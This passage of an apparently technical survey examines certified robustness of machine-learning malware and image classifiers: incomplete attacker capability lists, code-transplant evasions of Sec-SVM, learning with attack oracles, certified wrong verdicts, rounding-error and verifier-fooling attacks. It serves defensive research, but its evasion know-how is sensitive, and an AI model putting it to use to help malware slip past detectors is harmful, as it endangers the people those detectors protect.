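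Restricting the adversary to one-way changes, such as additions, also works, because step 1 needs a rewrite in each direction. The rule "flag when a is at least 2" always finishes, flags some programs and passes others, and a flagged program stays flagged when strings are added. Changes that the adversary can make in both directions are harmless if the detector can first convert all versions to a standard form, for example by renaming every variable according to a fixed scheme.

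The last workaround is to guarantee detection for only some programs, such as every rewrite of one particular piece of malware M. By the construction in step 3, the detector must then also flag some programs that do nothing, since otherwise we could again use its verdicts to determine which programs finish. These false alarms matter little because the flagged programs contain malicious code that never runs, and few people would want to use them.

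### What real lists leave out

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues explain what they left out of AutoRobust's capability set and experiments, and why. Their exclusions are a useful guide to what other capability lists are likely to omit.

| Left out | Reason | Who might do it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of report entries | It would require rewriting the source code | The malware's author |
| Replacement of system functions | It might break the program | An attacker who has tested equivalent functions |
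| Changes to source code | There may be unlimited ways to produce the same behaviour | The malware's author |
| Network behaviour | Safety rules forbade a connection | Any malware that contacts a server |
| Rebuilding the altered programs | It would have taken years | Every real attacker |

Excluding changes to source code makes sense for an adversary who rents malware, but the threat model also includes people who write it. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues justify the exclusion partly because program equivalence is undecidable and partly because they think attackers are more likely to alter compiled programs. Undecidability explains why nobody can list all possible changes to source code, but it does not make people who write malware less likely to use some of them.

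Malware that stays inactive when it detects a virtual machine also removes entries from its report, and the attacker doesn't have to rewrite it for each attack. AutoRobust's disguised sandbox makes this less likely, but its agent never removed entries during training, and the classifier never trained on reports with entries removed.

AutoRobust's capability set also forbids replacing system functions, whereas Gimenez and colleagues designed ERDALT with exactly that change in mind. The hardened multiclass model relied on system functions more than on anything else, so if attackers can replace them, hardening may have made the classifier depend on what a real attacker can change. Nobody knows how far p would fall in this case, because the agent was never allowed to replace a system function.

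The test had no network connection, which limited the programs and behaviour it covered but not the transformations. None of the 13 categories in the report summary covers network activity. Malware with a connection could download further code and produce entries that the researchers never saw. Those entries might make the malware easier or harder to detect, so p could be too high or too low.

Editing reports instead of programs has a similarly uncertain effect. A real attacker has less control than the agent, because they must build a batch of changes into a new program and then wait for the sandbox to run it. But the code that makes the changes can also leave traces, so a real program may produce a report that the agent could not. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues suggest that an attacker could intercept the program's calls to the operating system. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that malware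 authors are known for this technique, so a defender may treat it as suspicious in itself.

A list can also cover every way of altering malware and still leave out attacks that start from a harmless program. Pierazzi and colleagues note that an attacker could transplant malicious code into a harmless app. They did not try it because they would have needed a collection of malware with the malicious lines marked, and they left open whether a small malicious part could get past a monotone classifier this way. In the toy example, an attacker could take a harmless program with no suspicious imports and add a malicious part that needs only one, and the rule "a is at least 2" would pass the result. The guarantee would still be true, since it covers only programs that the detector has flagged.

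### The attack on Sec-SVM

Sec-SVM's robustness depended on the unit used to measure an attack. The detector caps every feature's weight at w, so changing one yes-or-no feature lowers the score by at most w. An app whose score is s above the threshold can therefore evade detection only if the attacker changes at least s/w features. This lower bound is correct, and evasions of Sec-SVM did need more than 50 changed features on average. In an earlier attack on Android detectors, Grosse and colleagues had limited the adversary to 20 changed features. An evaluation of Sec-SVM with that limit would have missed many evasions.

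Pierazzi and colleagues studied an attacker who adds whole pieces of code from harmless apps, along with the other code each piece refers to, so one addition can switch on many features. If each piece supplied ten useful features, an evasion that needs 50 would take only five pieces.

The attack was tested on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malicious. The detector was trained on a random two thirds of the apps, so the training and test apps came from the same period, and the evasions cannot be due to malware that was newer than the detector. The low-confidence attack only had to bring a malicious app's score below the detection threshold, while the high-confidence attack had to bring it as low as the scores of many harmless apps.

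| Detector | Attack | Malicious apps flagged before the attack | Altered without a tool error | Evasions among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Low confidence | 5,330 | 89.5% | 100% |
| Drebin | High confidence | 5,330 | 85.0% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Low confidence | 4,108 | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | High confidence | 4,108 | 73.3% | 100% |

The 100% figure leaves out apps that the tool failed to process. If we count those as failed attacks, the low-confidence attack success rate against Sec-SVM is 80.4% and p is at most 0.196. These failures came from bugs in the software that analyses and modifies the apps, so a better tool would probably lower the bound on p.

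After the attack, Sec-SVM, the hardened detector, would detect about 805 of the 5,952 malicious test apps (13.5%), and the ordinary Drebin detector would detect about 560 (9.4%). This small difference is weak evidence that Sec-SVM is more robust, because both detectors would catch only apps on which the attack tool failed.

Evading Sec-SVM also took the attacker little extra work. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than 2,000, and general statistics of the altered apps differed little between the two detectors. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features overestimates the robustness of the defence. They tested the altered apps only by installing and starting them in an emulator, which Scano and colleagues consider too weak a check. However, the added code never runs, so it is less likely than changes to existing code to have disrupted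 the malicious function.

### Whether hardening carries over to other attacks

Hardening a classifier against the listed changes can also help against others. Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, retrained detectors that read a program's raw bytes and found that training with some types of attack can increase robustness to other types. CPS-VO's *Securing Safety-Critical Machine Learning Algorithms* (2023), a progress report on the project, says that data augmentation, which enlarges the training set with altered copies of programs, did not stop the most advanced attacks, but a general gradient-guided method from other fields did improve robustness. It also says that training with weaker versions of an attack usually helped against the full version, and in the best case cut one attack's success rate from 90% to 5%. That drop seems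 to involve two versions of the same attack, so it does not measure how well protection carries over to a different one.

Hardening a classifier against every attack separately is slow, so it would be valuable if hardening against one attack also protected against others. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* explains that both the retraining and the subsequent tests require many altered programs. Greedy training, which is faster and needs no altered programs, had shown some promise in earlier work but was far less effective.

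In other cases, training on the wrong changes gives little protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues (2023) studied this in *On the Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues summarise the result as showing that realistic attacks can be much more effective for hardening in fields where feature vectors don't translate directly into real objects. In some of the cases Dyrmishi and colleagues studied, though, unrealistic examples protected a model as well as realistic ones. In AutoRobust's own comparison, gradient-based training gave little protection, leaving the binary model's attack success rate almost unchanged.

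Hardening a classifier against some changes can even make it weaker against others. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues cite earlier work that found this effect. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that, for a simple statistical model, increasing robustness to one kind of perturbation must reduce robustness to another.

The toy detector can help explain why the results differ so much. Suppose its designer protects it against added strings by ignoring b, and has to choose a new threshold for a. The table gives the number of steps each program needs to evade the detector.

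| Rule | Adding strings: (3, 1), (6, 0) | Hiding imports: (3, 1), (6, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 2a − b is at least 3 | 3, 10 | 2, 5 |
| a is at least 2 | Never, never | 2, 5 |
| a is at least 3 | Never, never | 1, 4 |

With a threshold of 2, protection against added strings makes no difference to an adversary who hides imports. With a threshold of 3, which a designer might choose to avoid false alarms, that adversary needs one fewer step for each program. Both new rules also resist an adversary who replaces harmless strings, though they weren't designed to, because replacing strings affects the same feature as adding them. Protection is therefore more likely to extend to an unlisted change that affects the same features as the listed ones, and less likely to extend to one that affects the features the hardened classifier now uses instead.

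### A certificate in one distance and an attack in another

When a certificate limits the size of a change instead of listing transformations, the analyst has to choose how to measure size. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the input. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any one number. Both belong to a family of distances Lu, in which u determines how heavily the largest changes count. (The usual letter is p, which here stands for robustness.)

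Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, prove a theorem about what happens when the certificate uses one distance and the attacker another. Let the input consist of d numbers, and suppose that a certificate covers every change with an Lu size below r. Their Theorem 2 then gives the size at which evasions become possible for an attacker measured by Lv. If v is smaller than u, the limit is still r. If v is larger than u, it falls to

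d^(1/v − 1/u) · r.

The worst case for the defender is a change spread evenly over the input. If each of the input's d numbers changes by ε, the Lu size is ε · d^(1/u) and the Lv size is ε · d^(1/v). Setting the Lu size equal to r gives ε = r / d^(1/u), so the Lv size is r · d^(1/v − 1/u).

Image classifiers commonly take 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. The square root of 150,528 is about 388, so if every value changes by the same amount, an L2 radius of 2 guarantees the same verdict only for changes of up to 2/388 ≈ 0.005. Ordinary image files divide the range from 0 to 1 into 255 steps of about 0.004, so the guarantee covers a change of one step to every value. The same certificate also covers any change to only three values, because the L2 size of that change is at most √3 ≈ 1.73.

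The theorem does not prove that an evasion exists just beyond the limit. The classifier may withstand much larger changes to every value, but proving that would require a different certificate.

Some changes that preserve an object's meaning are very large under all of these distances. Cullen and colleagues mention rotating or shifting an image, which can alter nearly every pixel value while the picture still looks the same. Similarly, inserting one byte at the start of a 10 KB program file moves every later byte by one position, so a position-by-position comparison may find thousands of differences. A certificate for 137 replaced bytes would not cover this insertion, but RS-Del's certificate for 137 edits does, because edit distance counts the insertion as one edit.

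Cullen and colleagues suggest that researchers design certificates for the distance that matters in each application and try to cover several kinds of change at once. Calculating two certificates for the same object is not enough to cover both kinds of change together, because an adversary can combine a shift with a small change to every value in a way that neither certificate covers.

### What a partial list does to the attacker's costs

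Defenders can reply that a partial list still makes evasion more expensive. This is correct under a condition that we can write down. Suppose a certificate rules out every evasion that uses only listed changes and costs at most B, and let κ be the price of the cheapest unlisted change. Any evasion either uses only listed changes, and costs more than B, or uses at least one unlisted change, and costs at least κ. The minimal adversarial cost c* therefore satisfies

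c* ≥ min(B, κ).

In the toy example, suppose that adding a string costs $1 and hiding an import costs $200. The cheapest evasions of the original detector cost $3 for the program at (3, 1) and $10 for the one at (6, 0). With the monotone rule "a is at least 2", they cost $400 and $1,000, at least 100 times as much in each case. Yet the two detectors have the same p at every budget T against an adversary who can do both, because T counts every transformation as one step.

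The reply is weak when κ is small. In the attack on Sec-SVM, a change outside the detector's model of the adversary took a minute or two of computing time. Development costs don't help the defender much either, since an attacker pays them once and can spread them over many programs. A tool that costs $50,000 to build and alters 10,000 programs adds only $5 to the cost of each. Pierazzi and colleagues consider commercial evasion services a realistic threat, and customers of such a service would not need the skills that the list omits.

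Cullen and colleagues accept that an incomplete certificate can still improve security, but they object that people who hear of a "guarantee" may neglect other protections and end up less secure than before. They offer no measurements to support this claim about how organisations behave. They also call the size of a certified region a reliable proxy for the attacker's effort, but elsewhere they reject certificates as a measure of effort because attackers who can see a certificate can use it to guide their search. These two statements are compatible only if the defender keeps the certificates secret.

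κ also changes over time. Gimenez and colleagues call their monotone detector certifiably robust "assuming the risk analysis is correctly updated as attacker capabilities evolve". If someone releases a tool that removes imports from compiled programs, κ falls for every attacker who can obtain it. A detector that counts imports then becomes easier to evade, even though the detector and its proof have not changed.

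## Learning a robust classifier without knowing the capabilities

A defender who can't write down a complete capability set may still have access to an attacker. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, found that for some families of classifiers, but not others, a learning algorithm can produce a provably robust classifier for any capability set by querying an attacker, without seeing the set. They also found that the strongest guarantees require an attacker who finds an evasion whenever one exists.

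### Robust risk

Learning theory measures success by robust risk, the probability that a randomly drawn object has at least one reachable variant that the classifier gets wrong. For a classifier h and an object z with correct label y,

robust risk of h = E[ max over z′ in R(z) of 1{h(z′) ≠ y} ],

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the population. Each object belongs to its own reachable set, so ordinary errors count too.

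Robust risk combines p, the detection rate and false alarms in one number. The detector in the earlier example withstands the adversary on 76% of all malware. If malware makes up 10% of a population and the detector also flags 1% of the harmless programs, which nobody alters, its robust risk is 0.1 · 0.24 + 0.9 · 0.01 = 3.3%. This risk seems small even though the detector can miss almost a quarter of all malware, because malware is only a tenth of the population. Even a detector that flags nothing would have a robust risk of only 10%.

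### An oracle that never misses

An oracle is a device that answers one type of question, however it finds the answers. A perfect attack oracle takes a classifier and a labelled object, and either returns a reachable variant that the classifier gets wrong or confirms that none exists.

Montasser and colleagues' simplest algorithm, CycleRobust, uses this oracle together with an online learner, a method that updates its rule after each mistake:

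1. For each training object, ask the oracle for a variant that the current rule gets wrong.
2. If there is one, give it to the learner with the correct label, and continue with the updated rule.
3. Repeat until the oracle finds nothing in a complete pass through the training set.

How soon CycleRobust stops depends on how many mistakes the learner can make. The Littlestone dimension L is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on even the best learner by showing it one object at a time and revealing the label after each guess. The opponent may choose the labels freely as long as at least one rule in the family fits all of them. CycleRobust therefore updates its rule at most L times, and with m training objects it needs at most m(L + 1) queries, including the final pass.

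The result also holds for new objects. At most L training objects led to an update, and CycleRobust would have produced the same rule without the others. Those others therefore work like a test set on which the rule made no errors. With probability 1 − δ,

robust risk ≤ 2(L ln 4 + ln(1/δ)) / (m − 2L).

For L = 4, a training set of 350 objects is enough for a robust risk below 5% with 95% confidence, and the oracle has to answer at most 1,750 queries.

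The proof assumes that some rule in the family has zero robust risk, which is a strong assumption for a malware detector. Without it, a variant of the algorithm guarantees a robust risk of at most twice the lowest in the family, plus a small margin. If the best rule has a robust risk of 5%, the bound is a little over 10%. Another algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the lowest robust risk, but it first runs CycleRobust on every subset of the training data. This is infeasible for 350 objects, which have more than 10¹⁰⁵ subsets.

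### Sixteen possible adversaries

Suppose a version of the toy detector reads only a, the number of suspicious imports. Half the population consists of copies of a malicious program with 17 suspicious imports, and the other half consists of copies of a harmless program with none. The adversary can hide the malicious program's suspicious imports until as few as u are left, where u is an unknown number from 1 to 16. Updates to the harmless program may give it up to u − 1 suspicious imports. The rule "flag when a is at least u" then has a robust risk of zero, and every other rule has a robust risk of at least 1/2.

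Suppose u is 6 and the oracle reveals as little as possible by always returning the misclassified variant closest to the starting program. The learner always tests a rule from the middle of those still possible.

| Rule tested | Starting program | Oracle's answer | Values of u still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is at least 9 | Malicious | Evasion at a = 8 | 1 to 8 |
| a is at least 5 | Harmless | False alarm at a = 5 | 6 to 8 |
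| a is at least 7 | Malicious | Evasion at a = 6 | 6 |
| a is at least 6 | Both | No variant found | 6 |

The learner makes three mistakes here. It would make four if u were 1, and it never makes more than four because a family of 16 thresholds has Littlestone dimension 4.

Any learner needs at least four queries in the worst case, because this oracle has only two possible answers to each query, so three queries can distinguish at most eight adversaries. More training data would not reduce this number, since unaltered programs contain no information about u. With 1,024 possible thresholds, the learner needs at least ten queries. If a could be any real number and the adversary could stop anywhere, no finite number of queries would be enough.

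Montasser and colleagues prove more generally that a family is learnable with a perfect attack oracle, for every possible capability set, exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. The number of queries required is less clear. For thresholds it grows in proportion to L, but for an arbitrary family they could prove only a lower bound that grows like log log L. At L = 65,536, that bound is about two queries, whereas CycleRobust may need 65,537 for every training object.

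Computers store numbers with finite precision, so the Littlestone dimension of a real detector is finite, but it can be very large. A linear detector with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each has at most 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰ settings. A learner that follows the majority of the remaining settings eliminates at least half of them with every mistake, so L is at most 320,000. With that value, the formula above gives upper limits of about 18 million training objects and 6 trillion queries for a robust risk of 5%. The detector might need far fewer, but these limits are too high to be useful for planning a project. Montasser and colleagues describe their methods as perhaps not easy to implement yet.

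### What a known list saves

When the defender knows the reachable sets, the relevant quantity is the VC dimension d rather than the Littlestone dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of objects that the rules in a family can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds, even on the real numbers. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that learning a robust classifier for known reachable sets takes at most a constant factor more training data than ordinary learning in the worst case.

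Not knowing the list therefore increases the number of queries more than the amount of training data. Montasser and colleagues' second algorithm, RLUA, needs an amount of training data that doesn't depend on L. It submits artificial classifiers that are correct only on variants resembling those it has already seen, so the oracle has to return a new kind of variant if one exists. But the number of queries grows exponentially with d and with the dual VC dimension d*, which is the VC dimension with the roles of objects and rules exchanged. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) reduced this growth to a polynomial, although the number of queries is still proportional to L.

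Montasser shows that hardening can fail even with a known list. In some families with a VC dimension of 1, a rule can withstand every attack on the training objects and still fail on new ones, however much data the learner has. Every method that outputs a single rule from such a family has this problem. Montasser's algorithm instead trains about d* robust rules on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. Each rule may have variants that fool it, but for most new objects no single variant fools a majority of the rules. He also proves that fewer than d* rounds of training can fail regardless of the amount of data.

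### Choosing among candidate lists

The standard theory fixes one type of change that the adversary can make. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) calls this a major drawback because a learner can't realistically know the type. Defenders usually know something about the adversary, however, and Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, study a middle case in which the true adversary is one of several known candidates.

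The problem is easiest when the candidate adversaries form a sequence from weaker to stronger. An unknown budget produces such a sequence, because an adversary allowed ten transformations can reach everything it could reach with five. Lechner and colleagues prove that the learner then needs no oracle if some rule in the family fully withstands the true adversary. The learner prepares for the strongest candidate that some rule can withstand on the training data, and this candidate is at least as strong as the true adversary. The method works for every family with a finite VC dimension d, but their bound on the training data grows like d · 2ᵈ, which is about 21 million at d = 20.

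The sixteen adversaries in the toy example don't form such a sequence. A lower u gives more variants to the malicious program but fewer to the harmless one, so the learner can't prepare for the strongest adversary.

Even an ordered sequence is not enough if no rule withstands the true adversary completely. Lechner and colleagues show this with three objects, say a malicious program, a harmless program and an ambiguous file. The malicious program makes up a quarter of the population and the harmless one makes up the rest. Only the malicious program can turn into the ambiguous file under the first candidate, but both programs can under the second.

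| Verdict on the ambiguous file | Robust risk, first candidate | Robust risk, second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0 | 3/4 |
| Pass | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The best verdict depends on which candidate is correct, but the training data are the same for both. The learner can find the best verdict with one query, asking whether the harmless program has a variant that the first rule flags. Lechner and colleagues show that a learner with a perfect oracle can handle any ordered sequence of candidates, using a number of queries that grows with the square of the training set's size and doesn't depend on L.

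The candidates may also form several separate sequences, for instance if the defender knows neither the budget nor whether the adversary adds strings or hides imports. Even two sequences can make learning impossible without an oracle. A learner that has an oracle can train a rule for each sequence and then use queries to combine the rules. The number of extra queries depends only on the logarithm of the number of sequences. *Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) considers an opponent who chooses the original objects as well as the changes. Its bounds on the number of mistakes also grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so the defender can include unlikely candidates without raising the bounds much.

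Another option is to let the classifier abstain. Lechner and colleagues count an abstention as an error only if nobody has altered the object. Their method, which requires no oracle, trains one rule per sequence and gives a verdict only when all the rules agree. The rule for the true adversary is usually right about altered objects, so a unanimous verdict is usually right too.

For some families, abstaining works even against an unknown adversary. The classifier gives a verdict only when all the rules that fit the training data agree. In the toy example, all 16 rules flag programs with 16 or 17 imports and pass the one with none, but they disagree about every number from 1 to 15. The classifier is therefore never wrong about an altered program, whatever u is, but it abstains on all those with 1 to 15 imports. A mail service could hold these files for an analyst, but an attacker could then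 keep the analysts busy by sending thousands of them.

### Where the uncertainty goes

A perfect attack oracle is an optimal attacker. When every transformation has one outcome, V* for a flagged malicious program is either 1 or 0, and the oracle's answer gives its value. A defender with this oracle could estimate p for any existing detector by submitting a random sample of programs, without a list or a proof. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) studies a related problem, in which a third party tries to certify a classifier with a limited number of queries.

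Montasser and colleagues acknowledge, however, that someone has to specify the capability set to build the oracle. An exact solver for tree ensembles, for example, is a perfect oracle only for the changes encoded in its constraints. If the specified set is incomplete, so is the oracle, and the learner cannot detect this. They suggest combining the oracles for several types of change by calling each in turn. This covers every variant that a single type of change can produce, but not variants that require a sequence of different types.

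In the toy example, CycleRobust can fail if an oracle misses an attack. Suppose u is still 6, but the attack tool cannot get below 8 imports. It finds the evasion at a = 8 and the false alarm at a = 5, so the learner switches to "flag when a is at least 7". The tool then finds no errors on either program, and CycleRobust stops. An adversary who gets the count down to 6 can still slip every copy of the malicious program past this rule, so the robust risk is 1/2 instead of zero.

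Repeating a query helps if the misses are random. If a tool has an independent 50% chance of missing each evasion on every attempt, it misses only about one in a thousand after ten attempts. Repetition doesn't help with evasions that the tool can never find. Learned attackers can never find some evasions because their actions are restricted and they observe only part of the state.

For an imperfect attacker, Montasser and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, which covers only future attacks by the same attacker. The learner updates its rule after every successful attack and stops when a rule has survived enough attacks in a row. Suppose L = 4 and the learner stops after 90 consecutive failed attacks. It then uses at most five rules and faces at most 450 attacks. A rule that this attacker evades more than 5% of the time has less than a 1% chance of surviving 90 independent attacks, so the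 chance that any of the five does so is below 5%. The guarantee assumes that the attacker doesn't learn between attempts, and a different attacker may evade the final rule every time.

*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) replaces the oracle with recorded examples of altered data. A neural network learns the reachable sets from these examples. As with ERDALT's sample attacks, the result depends on whether the examples cover the changes that adversaries will make.

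In the last form of access that Montasser and colleagues consider, the defender learns from attacks on the deployed classifier. If the defender sees every successful variant, learns its correct label and updates the classifier before the next attempt, no attacker can succeed more than L times. This holds even for attackers who adapt or invent new transformations, as long as some rule in the family withstands everything they can do. The bound depends on updating after each success, so if the defender needs a week to discover an evasion, every copy sent during that week gets through. The limit is four successful attacks for the toy detector with 16 thresholds, but the only limit we have for the linear detector with 10,000 weights is 320,000.

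## What a certificate leaves open when the list of capabilities is complete

Even if the capability set contains everything the adversary can do and the proof has no gaps, the certificate establishes only that the classifier's verdict is stable. A stable verdict can still be wrong, as Cullen and colleagues state in Theorem 1 of *Position*. Because an incorrect verdict can also be certified, the existence of a certificate does not show whether somebody has tampered with the input.

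For example, a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class 75% of the vote gets a certificate for every input. With RS-Del's formula and 99.5% deletion, the certified radius is 57 bytes for every file. If that class is "harmless", the classifier passes all malware, with a certificate for each file.

An evaluator who measures p avoids this problem by starting from programs known to be malicious, so a certificate for a flagged program protects a correct verdict. The problem arises when a deployed detector issues certificates for incoming files whose true class is unknown. A file certified as "harmless" may be a harmless program, malware that the detector never recognised, or malware that someone altered until it passed.

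In the toy detector, an adversary can add eight harmless strings to the program at (3, 1), which lowers its score to −3. The program would still pass if someone removed any five strings. A system that certified verdicts against five added or removed strings would therefore certify the detector's wrong verdict on this program.

### Certified evasions

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes an attack on image classifiers protected by randomised smoothing. The attack adds smooth shading to a picture. The altered picture still looks natural, but it is far enough from the original to lie outside the original's certified region. The attack adjusts the shading until the classifier assigns the same wrong label to most of 400 noisy copies, so the altered picture also receives a large certificate. It found an evasion for every picture on which the classifier gave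 a verdict. A version restricted to grey shading succeeded on 98.5% of them.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the altered pictures had larger average certified radii than the originals at all four noise levels. At a noise level of 0.5, for example, the average was 0.65 for the altered pictures and 0.47 for the originals. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the altered pictures had a larger average only at the lowest of three noise levels. Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes there, so a full search might have found larger radii.

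A small radius is an unreliable warning sign that an input has been altered. Altered inputs often lie near the boundary between classes, but Cullen and colleagues call using the radius to detect them a heuristic without theoretical support, and on CIFAR-10 it would have cast more suspicion on unaltered inputs than on altered ones. The certificates are still true, as Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge, because the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout the certified region.

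### When the right answer changes inside the certified region

A certificate can also guarantee the same label for inputs that should be labelled differently. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, examined a handwritten-digit classifier with a proven accuracy of 87% under any change of up to 0.4 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered digits within this limit so that people would read them differently, and asked 40 people to label the results.

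For 100 automatically altered images, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with human labelers only 63% of the time. For 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it rested on the assumption that a change of 0.4 per pixel never turns one digit into another.

Choosing a better distance is hard. Tramèr and colleagues consider a distance that always places an object closer to members of its own class than to members of any other. Anyone with such a distance could classify perfectly by giving each new object the label of its nearest known example, so finding the distance is as hard as solving the classification problem.

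For malware, restricting the adversary to transformations that preserve function avoids the difficulty, because everything the adversary can produce is still malicious. Prompt filters still have the problem, because added words can turn a fragment that looks harmful into a harmless question, like the earlier one about Linux. If the filter flags the fragment, erase-and-check is guaranteed to flag the harmless question too.

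### False alarms and accuracy

A detector that flags every file has p = 1 against every adversary, so a value of p means little without the false-alarm rate. Accuracy is a poor substitute for that rate because it counts false alarms and missed malware together. The hardened binary model of Tsingenopoulos and colleagues was 99.1% accurate on unaltered reports, and about a third of their collection was harmless. If the test data had the same mix, the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from zero (if every error was missed malware) to about 2.7% (if every error was a false alarm).

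If an organisation scans a million files, of which 1,000 are malicious, the same accuracy figure could mean no false alarms or about 27,000. In the second case, at least 96% of the alarms would be false, and staff might well start to ignore them.

### An attacker with fifty programs

Even a high p gives limited protection against an attacker who has many programs to choose from. If p is 0.98 and the attacker has 50 independent starting programs, the chance that at least one of them can evade detection is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

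| Starting programs | Chance of at least one evasion, p = 0.98 | Chance of at least one evasion, p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 50 | 64% | 5% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |
| 500 | More than 99.9% | 39% |

These figures assume the best possible adversary, and a weaker one would succeed less often. They also assume that each program's chance of evading is independent of the others. Fifty close relatives from one malware family might all evade or all fail, in which case the chance that at least one evades stays near 2%. An attacker who knows this would collect programs that differ from one another.

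If every flagged program provably stays flagged under any alteration the attacker can make, having 500 programs instead of one helps the attacker only if the detector misses some of them before they are altered.

### New malware and new versions

The malware used to estimate p is always older than the malware that the detector will face. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues ran malware from 2017 to 2020 on Windows 7. Suppose a detector has p = 0.98 on the families in its test, and a new family with p = 0.5 then grows to a fifth of all malware. The overall p falls to 0.8 · 0.98 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.884. An attacker with 50 independent programs from the new mixture would almost certainly have at least one that can evade the detector.

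A detector's performance also changes over time, even without an attack. Pierazzi and colleagues trained and tested the Drebin detector on apps from the same period, and it flagged 90% of the malware. Herzog and colleagues tested the same design on 30 months of later apps, and its F1 was 30.5 despite monthly retraining. At that F1, if a detector still caught 90% of the malware, more than four out of five of its alarms would be false. The two studies used different collections of apps, so drift may not explain the whole difference.

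A certificate for one file stays valid as long as the classifier doesn't change. So does a universal claim, although it becomes less useful if the detector flags a shrinking share of new malware. Retraining is the usual remedy, but it produces a different classifier, so the defender must repeat any proof that depended on the old weights or on the old base classifier's votes. A proof that requires only non-negative weights still holds if retraining keeps them non-negative.

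### Rounding errors

Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for evasions that fall inside a certified region because of rounding. For a linear classifier with score w·x + b, the exact distance from an input x to the decision boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. If the computer rounds this distance up, some points within the certified radius lie on the other side of the boundary. The attack moves straight towards the boundary, stops at the certified radius and tries many nearby inputs whose values differ only in their last digits.

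Measuring the size of a change also involves rounding, so Jin and colleagues used two tests. The lenient test measures the change with ordinary software, and the strict test requires an upper bound on the change's true size to lie within the radius. If the certificates were correct, every figure in the table would be zero.

| Classifier | Success, lenient test | Success, strict test |
|---|---|---|
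| Linear, random weights | About 50% | About 5% |
| Linear, handwritten digits, highest of 45 models | 23.24% | 0.16% |
| Small neural network, verified by an exact solver | 15.83% | Not tested |

Many of these violations matter little in practice. In one example the radius was wrong only in the 13th decimal place, and an adversary who can make a change of size 1 can usually make one that is a trillionth larger. But the error grows with the number of calculations and the size of the values, and subtracting a fixed safety margin from the radius does not restore the proof. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers that they could still attack successfully after reducing the radius by 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that is sure to contain it. With it, the attack's success rate against the random linear classifiers fell to zero.

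Rounding can do more damage to randomised smoothing that adds noise to numbers. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives an example where the certified radius is 1.26 but an evasion exists at a distance of 0.8. The paper's corrected method takes essentially the same time as the uncorrected one on inputs with a limited set of values, such as image pixels, and gave very similar certificates for the image classifiers tested. RS-Del is less exposed because it makes its copies by keeping or deleting whole bytes, without doing arithmetic on them. Its radius is also a whole number, so rounding matters only when the unrounded value is extremely close to an integer.

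### The network that runs and the network in the proof

Even if a verifier rounds its own calculations carefully, its proof may describe a slightly different classifier from the one in use. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that verifiers bound the output a neural network would give in exact arithmetic. The deployed network rounds after each operation, so its output can depend on the order of the operations. In a common number format with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next.

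Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit this. A hidden part of the network detects the precision or order of the calculations and changes the output in one environment. All the verifiers they tested failed to bound the output of these networks correctly. In general, interval arithmetic only guarantees a bound on the exact result, but it can bound the deployed result if the analyst knows which order of operations gives the extreme values.

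These attacks require someone to tamper with the network before the defender verifies it. They are a reason for caution about networks from an untrusted supplier, but only weak evidence that certificates for honestly trained networks are wrong by a meaningful amount. A defender can reduce the risk by keeping the software, hardware and number format fixed and naming them in the guarantee. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit, as a way to verify the network that actually runs.

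### The rest of the product

An antivirus product usually combines several detection modules, and Tsingenopoulos and colleagues hardened only one. Whether a guarantee for one module extends to the whole product depends on how the product combines the modules' verdicts. If it blocks a file whenever any module flags it, the product is at least as robust as the certified module. If another module can override the detection, for instance because the file carries a trusted signature, the adversary can attack that module instead.

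The product also needs a rule for what to do when analysis fails. If it lets through files that crash its sandbox, an adversary who can cause a crash gets past the product without changing the classifier's verdict.

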